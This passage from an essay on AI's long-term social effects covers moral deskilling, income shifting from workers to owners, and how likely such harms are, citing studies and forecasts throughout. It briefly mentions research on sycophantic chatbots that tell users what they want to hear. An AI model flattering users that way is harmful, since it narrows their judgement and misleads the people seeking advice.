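This is probably better evidence about temptation than about skill. The man knows that cheating is wrong, and he might report his next roll honestly if he had to do it himself. But because the machine reports for him, he doesn't have to choose between the money and the truth. If Vallor is right, missing many such choices would eventually make him worse at handling them, but the experiments were too short to test this.

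Medicine offers clearer evidence that people can lose a skill when AI helps them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI that points out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

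The colonoscopy evidence suggests that a skill can fade within months, but not that moral skill does, since it is only an analogy. Noticing that a colleague is upset resembles noticing a growth because both depend on having learned what to look for. But a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, while people often never learn whether they misread a colleague. Most people also practise dealing with others every day, while a doctor may have no other place to practise colonoscopy.

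### A model in which nobody's values change

A society could also become less cooperative without anyone losing skill or changing their values. In a November 2026 paper, Ao and Wu show how this could happen, using a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others on their behalf.

Strangers meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. In the paper's numerical example, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, and so want to cooperate if they expect the other person to. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

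Without AI, conditional cooperators risk cooperating only if they make up at least half of the population. If they make up 40%, everyone cheats and gets a payoff of 1, and the cooperators' good intentions make no difference.

Now a company offers a "moral AI" that is unable to cheat, and everyone can see who uses it. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of this AI knows that cooperating is safe. Solving the model for a population with 40% conditional cooperators, 70% of them adopt the moral AI, while the selfish people all keep an AI that can cheat. The average payoffs are:

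| | Without AI | With moral AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators who use the moral AI | 1 | 1.20 |
| Cooperators who don't | 1 | 1.56 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 2.12 |

Everyone is better off at first, but selfish people gain the most because they can exploit those whose moral AI won't cheat. Cooperators who use the moral AI accept the lower payoff because they value cooperation itself.

Ao and Wu then assume that the type with higher payoffs becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators falls, so users of the moral AI meet fewer people who will return their cooperation, and demand for it falls too. The decline stops when conditional cooperators make up one sixth of the population. By then nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone cheats again and gets 1. Without the moral AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

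The result depends on details of the technology. If people can identify a stranger's AI only 80% of the time, the moral AI is less useful and the decline stops earlier, at about 21%. If the moral AI occasionally lets its user cheat, the decline can go slightly further. If people can refuse to deal with anyone whose AI can cheat, everybody may adopt the moral AI, and then the decline never starts. But in other possible outcomes the selfish still do better, and the model doesn't predict which outcome will occur.

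The model assumes that more profitable traits spread. This is reasonable for firms, because a firm that earns more can expand, but more doubtful for people's characters. Children don't simply copy whoever is richest, and a known cheat may lose friends and customers, which can't happen in the model because strangers meet only once. The model is still a useful warning that a tool can improve behaviour now but leave fewer people who want to behave well. It doesn't include practice or skill, so it neither supports nor undermines Vallor's argument.

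### Ways to keep moral skill

AI might also improve people's moral skill, which Vallor calls moral upskilling. An AI could point out to soldiers what matters morally on the battlefield and show them where their past decisions fell short of their own standards. Lazar and colleagues suggest that a parent whose robot does the shopping and cooking could be more involved with their children. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) suggests treating judgement as a limited resource. A nurse who has fewer small decisions to make during a shift might make a better decision about a frightened patient.

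Nobody has yet shown that these possibilities occur. The parent may spend the spare hour watching films made just for him. Some of the chores may also have been moral practice, since cooking for a family involves noticing who is unhappy and deciding who gets the last potato.

An AI could ask questions instead of judging who was right. When Nadia wants to know whether she was wrong, it could ask how Tom looked when she said it and what she would have wanted in his place. This would leave the judgement to her. It might also counter the narrow focus on oneself that Cheng and colleagues found in sycophantic advice.

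Many users won't want questions, because they came for an answer. Sharma and colleagues point out that a person in danger needs help with safety first, and a woman whose partner has just hit her shouldn't have to reflect on her values before she gets the number of a shelter. A question such as "Don't you think he was hurt?" can also steer someone as firmly as an answer does, because it implies that he was.

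Organisations could keep people in practice by returning some decisions to them. Lazar and colleagues propose that an AI refer a random sample of each kind of decision to people for their input. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 benefit claims a month. It might pass 50 to officials, who would decide each claim before seeing the AI's answer and then discuss any differences. The officials would get practice and feedback, including on easy cases, from which beginners learn the most. However, those 50 claimants would wait longer and might get worse decisions.

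Wong thinks it is a mistake to leave the problem to individual users or designers. People don't choose their technology as freely as that assumes, and designers have limited power over how a society lives. Wong draws on Confucian ethics, in which people learn virtue through rituals, meaning shared customs for things like greeting a guest or caring for a parent. Wong proposes building such customs into the way people use machines. A custom of apologising in person, for instance, would protect the practice of apologising better than each person's resolve to avoid the AI. But customs are hard to create on purpose, and anomie would make it harder.

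Of these proposals, only training has been tested, and only in pilots. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes trials of "moral exercises" with 13 employees of a company in Milan, 20 researchers at a workshop and 15 students. Participants considered an AI tool, such as a chatbot that tutors students, and wrote a recommendation for using it responsibly. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their recommendations aloud, without comment, while the others wrote down what they heard. The employees' session lasted half a day and included a group discussion to rank the recommendations. The other sessions lasted 90 minutes.

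The employees rated the session 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection, and all of them gave 5 to the idea that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. The company also used the results to develop its tool. The researchers, who were discussing an imaginary university, tended to write stock phrases such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo suggest that the topic may have seemed more theoretical to this group. If so, exercises are probably more effective when they concern people's real work.

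Nobody tested whether the participants noticed more or judged better afterwards, and there was no comparison group. An exercise also lacks the stakes of a real decision, a problem Vallor raises about war games and simulators. This problem seems less serious for everyday skills. Pilots and surgeons learn from simulators, and practising a difficult conversation with an actor may well help someone hold a real one.

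### When better outcomes outweigh lost practice

If machines make better moral decisions than people, perhaps people should let machines decide, even if people lose the skill as a result. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog in 2022, argues that a state must not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk, whether of death or of moral or psychological harm. It concludes that a state would have a duty to use autonomous weapons if they followed the laws of war as well as weapons under human control do, and if nothing else reduced the risk to soldiers as much.

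Vallor accepts that saving civilian lives has to count, but holds that moral skill is also valuable in itself. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts even though factories make good furniture, and Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would be much worse. Vallor would therefore limit automated weapons to situations where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and keep people practising moral judgement elsewhere.

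Preserving moral skill is a weak reason to keep a decision in human hands when mistakes harm other people. If an AI judge convicted half as many innocent people as human judges do, an innocent man convicted by a human judge could rightly object to being imprisoned so that judges could stay in practice. Preserving skill is a much stronger reason in the case of apologies, because part of what the other person wants is the effort itself. So it seems sensible to delegate decisions that can badly harm others and that people can check, and to keep those whose value depends on who makes them.

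Lazar and colleagues also mention two practical reasons to keep the skill, even for someone who cares only about outcomes. First, automated systems tend to fail on unusual cases, which require the most skill, and people learn to handle these by first handling ordinary ones. Second, AI systems learn from past decisions, so if moral views improve, somebody has to notice that the old answers are now wrong. For example, an AI trained on the opinions of 1950 would have given confident advice about unmarried mothers based on views that many people now reject.

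More capable AI would probably handle more unusual cases itself, and might identify mistakes in old moral views. It would also give better advice than the sycophantic chatbots in today's experiments. But people have less reason to make a decision themselves if AI makes it well, so they would more quickly lose chances to practise moral judgement. If AI stays under human control, its operators still decide what instructions to give it. The more capable the AI is, the more harm it can do by following the instructions of an operator with poor judgement.

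New technology may change which moral skills people need without reducing how many they need. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that soldiers still need the traditional virtues and point to the moral conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. A pilot who watches a man through a camera makes a moral decision about whether to kill him, and may have more time for it than a soldier in a trench. This example is good evidence that distance doesn't abolish moral skill, but it can't show what happens when the drone decides, because these pilots still make the decision themselves.

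### How to test for deskilling

Lazar and colleagues proposed a short experiment in which participants would make moral decisions alone, make them jointly with a machine, or leave them to the machine. They would then have a chance to cheat on a task. If those who had left the decisions to the machine cheated more, that would suggest that delegation temporarily weakens moral restraint. It wouldn't show a loss of skill, because people don't lose a skill in an hour, and those who cheat may know that they are cheating.

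A direct test would have to last at least a year and end with participants working without AI. New managers would suit it because they settle disputes, give bad news and decide who gets the unpopular shifts. Researchers would randomly assign them to an AI that gives verdicts and drafts messages, an AI that only asks questions, or no AI for these matters. Comparing the question-asking group with the other two would show whether any harm comes from using AI at all or from letting it decide.

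Every manager would face new cases without AI before the year began, at its end and six months later. One might be a meeting with an actor playing an employee who says he is fine but isn't. Judges who didn't know which group a manager belonged to would score whether she noticed, what reasons she considered and how she treated him. They wouldn't score her verdict, since a different verdict could reflect a change of values rather than a loss of skill. A test unrelated to morality, such as planning a budget, would show whether she had become worse at thinking for herself in general. Her staff could also report how she treated them, because people may behave better in a test than at work.

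The study would need about 400 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. It would also have to record how often managers in the third group used an AI anyway. Agreeing on the scores would be hardest, because people disagree about what good judgement is. But they agree more about bad judgement, and most judges would mark down a manager who didn't notice that the man in front of her was close to tears.

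Even this study of managers would miss people who never acquire the skill, because managers are already adults. To study that, researchers would have to follow children who start asking an AI to settle their quarrels at different ages. Few parents would let researchers assign that age at random, so the evidence about children is likely to be observational and to arrive after many of them have grown up.

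## Uneven flourishing

Uneven flourishing is a society-wide gap between people who become more capable through the way they use AI and people who become less capable. For example, of two managers with the same AI assistant, one may use it to check her own drafts and become better at handling people, while the other may send whatever it writes and become worse.

People with the same income can differ greatly in how well their lives go. Suppose two brothers lose their jobs to AI and the state pays them both the same amount. One learns the cello and looks after his grandchildren, while the other spends his days with an AI companion and stops answering the phone.

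Something similar has happened to whole countries. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per head from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109. The earnings per head are national averages, though, and most families in Equatorial Guinea received none of the money.

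Income gaps can also widen while people's quality of life becomes more equal. If AI made its owners ten times richer and produced a cheap cure for dementia, the income gap would widen, but families who can't afford nurses would gain the most from the cure.

Uneven flourishing differs from unequal status because flourishing isn't relative. Everyone in a village can become healthier at once.

### Measuring the gap

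Researchers usually measure flourishing by asking people about several parts of their lives. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's questionnaire, for example, has two questions each on happiness, health, purpose, character and close relationships, with answers from 0 to 10. Someone with an AI companion might give himself 8 for happiness and 2 for relationships, and an average alone would hide the low score. People also get used to their circumstances, which can affect their ratings, so it would help to ask factual questions too, such as how many friends they saw last month. Since lives were unequal before AI, researchers would need to isolate its effect by comparing people who got AI early with similar people who got it later.

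How bad a gap is depends on how one adds up different people's well-being. Suppose a society has four groups of equal size, with well-being of 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a scale with no upper limit. AI could lead to future A or future B:

| | Well-being of the four groups | Total | Sum of square roots | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 22 | 9.33 | 4 |
| Future A | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 26 | 10.16 | 5 |
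| Future B | 2, 4, 8, 14 | 28 | 9.98 | 2 |

B has the larger total. Summing square roots gives extra weight to the worse off, because a rise from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the sum, while a rise from 13 to 14 adds 0.14. By this measure, A is better than B, and B is better than today. Someone who judges a society by its worst-off group would consider B worse than no change.

The sum of square roots is lower in B than in A because the two lowest groups lose, and the gap itself has no separate effect on the sum. If those groups had stayed at 4 and 5 while the others rose to 8 and 14, the sum would be 10.81, higher than in A. Only someone who objects to the gap itself, or who cares mainly about the worst off, would still prefer A.

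The result also depends on where zero lies on the scale. If we add 3 to every number, B comes out ahead on the square roots, by 12.32 to 12.31. Surveys can identify who says they are doing badly, but they can't easily establish the point at which a life has no well-being at all. Reporting what happened to each group is therefore safer than relying on one combined figure.

### Income moving from workers to owners

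A country's income consists of a labour share, which goes to workers as pay and benefits, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings and companies. People have long worried that machines will shift income to their owners. Krugman (2026), in *Technology, Capital and Skills*, recounts that the economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not hurt workers, but had changed his mind by 1821.

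American workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) uses a different measure, which is also at a record low. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this measure was 63.9% in early 2000. The decline began long before chatbots, so AI can't be responsible for all of it. A lower share also doesn't necessarily mean lower pay, since profits may have grown faster than wages.

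Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that advanced AI could reduce the share of income that goes to workers to nearly zero. Their argument depends on how easily machines replace labour. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine owners in a town have 100 machines earning 10 each, or 1,000 in total, and buy 100 more. If the machines need people to run them, there won't be enough workers, so employers compete for staff and wages rise. Each machine might then earn only 4, and the owners receive 800. If the machines can run themselves, each might earn 8, and the owners receive 1,600.

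Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines. It is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Adding machines increases machine owners' share of income if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more capital also meant higher wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But they expect him to be right once AI and robots can do all the work.

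Most income would then depend on what people own, and people own very unequal amounts. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About 42% of Americans own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house would be no more useful in an automated economy than it is today.

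Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might reach 0.95, whereas the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality could rise further if some families keep saving more or investing better than others. If two equal fortunes grow by 10% and 8% a year, for example, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years. Today a talented child from a poor family can catch up by earning a high salary, but this would no longer be possible.

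Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may increase capital's share of income but doubts that it will reach 100%. Unless machines can perfectly replace people in every task, that would require capital to grow without limit, so another machine would have to be worth buying no matter how many already existed. Rapid progress makes this harder because equipment becomes obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return for waiting, every additional machine must return more than 33% a year. If returns fall below that, investment levels off, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

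This is a good objection to the claim that nearly everything will belong to the owners. It is less reassuring about inequality, since a capital share of 80% would leave workers with less than half their present share. Albrecht also points out that most measured elasticities are well below 1. But economists measured them on machines that needed workers, so they are weak evidence about machines that can run without them.

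Another objection is that people will always pay for some things because a human makes them, such as concerts. In Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the case for this starts with a person who has K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-made ones, and whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can give this person up to 10 points of satisfaction, and human-made goods can add at most 1. But someone who already has 5 units of machine-made goods gains only 0.07 points from 5 more, while the first unit of human-made goods adds 0.63. As machine-made goods become more plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on human-made goods, and the labour share rises towards 100%.

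Trammell doubts that this will happen, partly because other things, such as natural beaches, will also stay scarce. People may also keep spending on contests, such as lawsuits and wars, in which each side wants more machines than the other. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, and most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse, which is slow and bumpy, even if the ride were free. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy today, and if that share grew, a few stars could take most of the money.

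People's flourishing depends more on what they can buy than on their share of total income. If an economy grew from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share fell from 50% to 10%, workers' income would double from 50 to 100. They could afford better food and medicine than today, but not scarce goods such as lakeside houses.

The largest fortunes may matter more for the power they bring than for how well their owners live. Amodei notes that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's wealth equalled about 2% of American GDP, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. In a scenario Amodei can imagine, AI companies, chipmakers and related firms are worth about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes reach well into the trillions. Musk is ten million times as rich as someone with $70,000, but nobody's life is ten million times better than another's. Amodei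 worries mainly that a few people with so much money could control government policy.

### Countries and languages

Some people may miss the benefits of AI because of where they live or what language they speak. Of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, only about 1,000 have the digital and social foundations needed for meaningful inclusion in AI, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A quarter of the world's population is offline.

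Counting languages overstates how many people are left out, because many of the other 6,000 languages have few speakers, and many of those speakers also know a larger language. But a farmer may know enough of a second language to buy seed and not enough to describe his daughter's symptoms. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, so people with access to AI can still get a worse product.

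Access to AI is often not enough for people to benefit from it. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The United Nations panel credits the programme with saving the sight of thousands, but this depended on an existing network of clinics that provided follow-up treatment. In a district without clinics, the same software could detect the disease, but patients would have nowhere nearby to get treatment.

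Income gaps between countries could also stop closing. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import machines for their underused workers to operate. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to end under full automation, when factories would no longer need cheap labour. Countries rich in minerals or oil might still catch up a little, but income from natural resources is only about 5% of the world's total.

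More capable models may need less text to learn a language, so the language gap could shrink without much help, but the gap in ownership probably wouldn't. Being left out isn't always a loss, since a village without AI companions may keep group activities such as a choir.

### The same tool in different hands

An obedient assistant does what its users ask, so the result depends heavily on their requests. A student, for example, can ask for a hint or for the answer. In a survey of European secondary students that the United Nations panel cites, 56% used AI to gather information and 31% used it to produce complete solutions.

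The panel also describes a 2025 trial with nearly 1,000 secondary students in Türkiye. Compared with students who had no AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice, and those with a tutor designed to give hints did 127% better. When researchers later assessed what the students had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse. The tutor that gave hints reduced this harm.

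The trial shows that a tool's design matters. Self-control may matter too, although the trial doesn't show this directly. A disciplined student could use the ordinary chatbot as a tutor by asking only for hints, while a tired or bored student would copy its answers. Such differences could accumulate, because a student who has understood fractions can ask better questions about algebra. Adults differ in similar ways. Among Character.AI users, for example, heavy use was associated with lower well-being mainly in people who had few others to confide in.

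AI can also narrow differences in skill. Suppose a new call-centre worker helps 10 customers a day and an expert helps 20. An AI that suggests answers might raise the new worker's number to 17 but the expert's only to 21, because the expert already knew most of the answers. The United Nations panel concludes that AI may narrow skill gaps within tasks. But it may also widen the gaps between firms, regions and countries, and between capital and labour. If the new worker's pay doesn't rise with her output, for instance, her employer gets most of the benefit.

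These findings concern AI that assists workers, and they may not hold for AI that replaces them. An AI that can raise a beginner almost to the level of an expert may soon be able to do the work without the beginner. Amodei fears that AI will overtake people in order of ability, starting with the least able, and create an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass" whose members can't escape by retraining. But the panel points out that the occupations most exposed to AI so far are unusually skilled and well paid. In the next few years, AI might therefore reduce some professionals' advantage before it creates an underclass.

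The worse off will probably benefit most clearly from things so cheap that everyone can have them. In 1924, US President Calvin Coolidge's 16-year-old son died of an infected blister he got playing tennis. His father's money and position couldn't save him because antibiotics didn't exist yet. Today a cheap course of antibiotics protects a cleaner's son about as well as a president's. If AI produces more medicines like this, or a tutor for every child, the people with the worst doctors and schools will gain the most.

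### When nobody needs workers

Even cheap medicine reaches people only if someone runs the clinics. Drago and Laine argue that governments build schools and hospitals largely because healthy, educated people pay taxes, and that companies treat employees well because they need their work. If AI did the work instead, governments and companies would lose these reasons to treat people well. Drago and Laine compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals often neglect their citizens.

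Many parents would still want a human teacher for their children, but Drago and Laine argue that they wouldn't get one if they had no money and the state had no reason to pay for schools. The main worry in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of their series, is that society would have less incentive to care about people at all, with inequality between people a secondary concern. But if the owners of AI could still look after themselves, the result would be very uneven.

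The comparison with Oman shows that such neglect isn't inevitable, even without democracy. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers in states like Oman built welfare systems because they feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones. They also observe that leaders today need citizens for their economies and armies, which gives citizens some power over them.

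Democracies also have an electoral reason to look after people. They already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work but do vote. Trammell and Patel think full automation could make redistribution easier, because the state would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They add that people whose labour isn't needed may still hold power because they can cause destruction, though this would be an unpleasant basis for welfare.

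Pensioners are only a partial precedent for a population whose work is no longer needed, because their children and grandchildren work and armies still consist of people. Amodei also worries that democracy may stop functioning once the economy no longer needs most citizens. No country has been in this situation, since even the richest oil states still depend on human workers and soldiers.

### Taxes, public ownership and access

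Progressive taxation, which takes a larger share from people who have more, can directly reduce the gap between owners and everyone else. Amodei favours it and warns other rich people that if they oppose a sensible version, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Trammell and Patel want a progressive tax on capital itself, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They argue that people had expected to live long enough to spend about half of what they leave to their heirs, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do.

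Owners of capital can avoid a national tax by investing abroad. If machines earn 5% a year, an investor who puts all the returns into a country with lower taxes takes about a decade to double how much of their capital is there. At 100%, it takes about a year. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would have to be global. Albrecht objects that even a global tax would lead people to save less, so firms would have fewer machines and wages would fall. Lower wages would matter less if most people came to live mainly on what the state redistributes.

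Albrecht notes another economist's suggestion to tax consumption or land, which can't move abroad. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would support the poor but wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated.

With public ownership, the state or its citizens hold shares in companies and receive part of the profits. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil money, is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Such a fund can buy shares abroad, so it can still profit from capital that a tax would drive out of the country. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. A similar fund under Equatorial Guinea's president would probably do little for ordinary people.

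A fund would also have to be very large to replace wages. If Americans owned a fifth of the $30 trillion of companies in Amodei's scenario, their stake would be worth $6 trillion. Paying out 5% of that a year would give roughly 340 million people less than $900 each. The fund would have to own much of the wider economy too, or earn far higher returns. Trammell and Patel also suggest helping small savers pool their money so they can invest in private companies, which are now open mainly to the rich.

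Wide access to AI means cheap or free models that work in many languages, along with the internet connections, training and clinics that make them useful. It gives people the benefits of AI directly, but it doesn't give them an income or any claim on the owners' profits. The table shows which causes of uneven flourishing each remedy addresses.

| Cause | Progressive taxation | Public ownership | Wide access to AI |
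|---|---|---|---|
| Income moves to owners | Reduced, if capital can't escape | Reduced, if the stake is large | Untouched |
| Countries and languages are left out | Untouched, unless the money crosses borders | Untouched, unless poor countries own shares too | Reduced |
| People differ in skill and self-control | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched, and perhaps worse |
| Workers lose bargaining power | Untouched | Reduced, if citizens control the fund | Untouched |

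Taxation doesn't restore workers' lost bargaining power, and it also depends on that power, because people who have lost their influence can't make a government keep taxing the rich. It would therefore be safer to set up taxes and public funds while employers still need workers.

None of these remedies would do much for the brother who stopped answering the phone, because he already has an income and a good AI. The trial in Türkiye suggests that better design could help people like him. But while a school can give its pupils a tutor that withholds answers, an adult would have to choose one himself.

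## How likely these outcomes are

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, because no society has lived with AI much more capable than today's. But we can ask what would have to happen first, and how much of that is already happening.

### A forecast in four steps

Before one of these harms could spread through a society, four things would have to happen:

1. AI becomes capable enough to cause the harm.
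2. The AI stays under human control, since otherwise people have a different and probably worse problem.
3. The mechanism works on a large scale. For example, AI companions replace friends for most people rather than for a few.
4. Society fails to adapt through laws, new customs or people changing their minds.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four steps are independent and each has a probability of 0.7. The chance that all four happen is about 0.24. If each has a probability of 0.9, the chance is about 0.66. Two people who both consider every step likely can therefore disagree about whether the harm is likely.

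The estimate also depends on how many steps one divides adaptation into. To adapt, a society has to notice the harm, agree on a remedy and carry it out. If it has an 80% chance of success at each step, it adapts only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Someone who had guessed that society would probably cope might become less confident after doing this calculation.

The steps aren't independent, because the speed of progress affects several of them. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its summary of the May and June 2026 survey, reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves less time to adapt. The same is probably true of social harms. As an extreme case, suppose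 that every step is certain in half of all possible futures, and each has a probability of 0.4 in the other half. Each step still has an average probability of 0.7, but the probability that all four happen rises from 0.24 to 0.51.

Strong AI is harder to control than weak AI, which lowers the total probability. If people lost control only in futures with very capable AI, an overall 0.7 chance of keeping control would mean a 0.57 chance in those futures, and the total would fall from 0.24 to 0.20. The harms could also weaken control. Bengio and colleagues mention the argument that people whose judgement has declined may become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors.

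The first step is also much easier for some outcomes than for others. Today's chatbots are good enough for people to grow attached to them, but no existing machine could make all human effort redundant.

### Reasons to expect the harms

Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that some AI companions have tens of millions of active users. Regular users of companions mostly say they keep going for fun or out of curiosity, so the companions' popularity doesn't show that many users depend on them. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI at work rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

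Companies also have little reason to prevent harms they don't pay for. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure, and consider it worst when harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Most of the harms discussed here are like this. A company that delays a product to study its effects may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Many people also expect to use a technology they would rather avoid. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes a representative survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in Britain. In it, 48% said they would rather avoid AI, 41% were afraid of it, and only 24% considered it positive for humanity. Yet 43% expected to use it in future, and only 26% did not.

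Each of these people may be acting sensibly. An office worker who dislikes AI may still use it because her colleagues do and she doesn't want to fall behind. This is some evidence that society could drift into an outcome that few people want. But the survey was about AI in general, and most uses of it, such as summarising a long document, are probably harmless.

### Novels, television and leisure

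People have often feared that a new pastime would ruin society. In late eighteenth-century Germany, critics warned of a "reading mania" that would leave women and the young idle, overexcited and unfit for real life. Today parents worry instead that their children read too few novels. The fear of mass leisure is weaker evidence for or against such worries, because the leisure Keynes predicted never arrived.

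Television is a closer comparison, because it took up hours of people's evenings and kept them at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam estimated in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television and other electronic entertainment might account for about a quarter of the decline in Americans' civic involvement. The economist Benjamin Olken (2009) compared Indonesian villages whose television reception differed partly because of nearby mountains. Where reception was better, people took part in fewer social groups and trusted others less.

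Television probably did weaken social life, as its critics warned, but people went on marrying, working and voting. A reasonable first guess seems to be that AI companions will also do lasting harm that falls far short of social collapse. The harm could be greater because AI, unlike television, can give advice, remember a birthday or do someone's job.

Past adaptation is also hard to judge because people get used to losses. Someone who grew up with television doesn't miss the evenings his grandparents spent at the club. He may have adapted well, or he may not know what he is missing, and he would sound content either way.

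### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had changed the layout and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Similarly, before a hospital can use even an excellent diagnostic system, it has to test the system, change its own procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society will have time to form new norms and institutions.

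Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. By the end of 2025, workers were using AI for 5.7% of their work, which is still low but higher than the 4% most forecasters had expected.

Slow diffusion of AI protects people from some harms more than others. A company has to reorganise before AI can replace its accountants, but a lonely person can download an AI companion immediately. Slow diffusion is therefore a much better reason to think that anomie from mass unemployment is some way off than to think the same of dependence on companions. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that social harms are unlikely, and they count rising inequality and the erosion of social trust among the risks that matter even if AI is a normal technology.

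### People's power to correct course

Governments have shown they can act quickly on AI. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the survey that closed just before the suspension, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Voters might support more government action, since 66% of the British public in the King's College London survey wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development.

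These examples concern sudden dangers, though. Some forecasters expect smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a catastrophe, but a slow decline in friendship may never produce such an event. A law against harmful AI companions would also be harder to write than a ban on exports, because the same app can comfort one person and isolate another.

Individuals can also correct course by quitting AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert estimated that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month. Forecasters noted that a minority of heavy users raises this average, so it doesn't show that most users are hooked. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT users gave up AI for $40 a week and became less lonely. Many people could therefore probably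 stop if they noticed a problem, but those who most need to stop would find it hardest.

AI might also help society foresee these harms. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But governments need answers to conditional questions, such as how much loneliness would fall if a country limited teenagers' use of AI companions, and Alexander lists these among the remaining challenges. Even a good forecast would not help much if voters or companies had reasons to ignore it.

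### What 2026 did to earlier forecasts

In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. When company heads predicted something within six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

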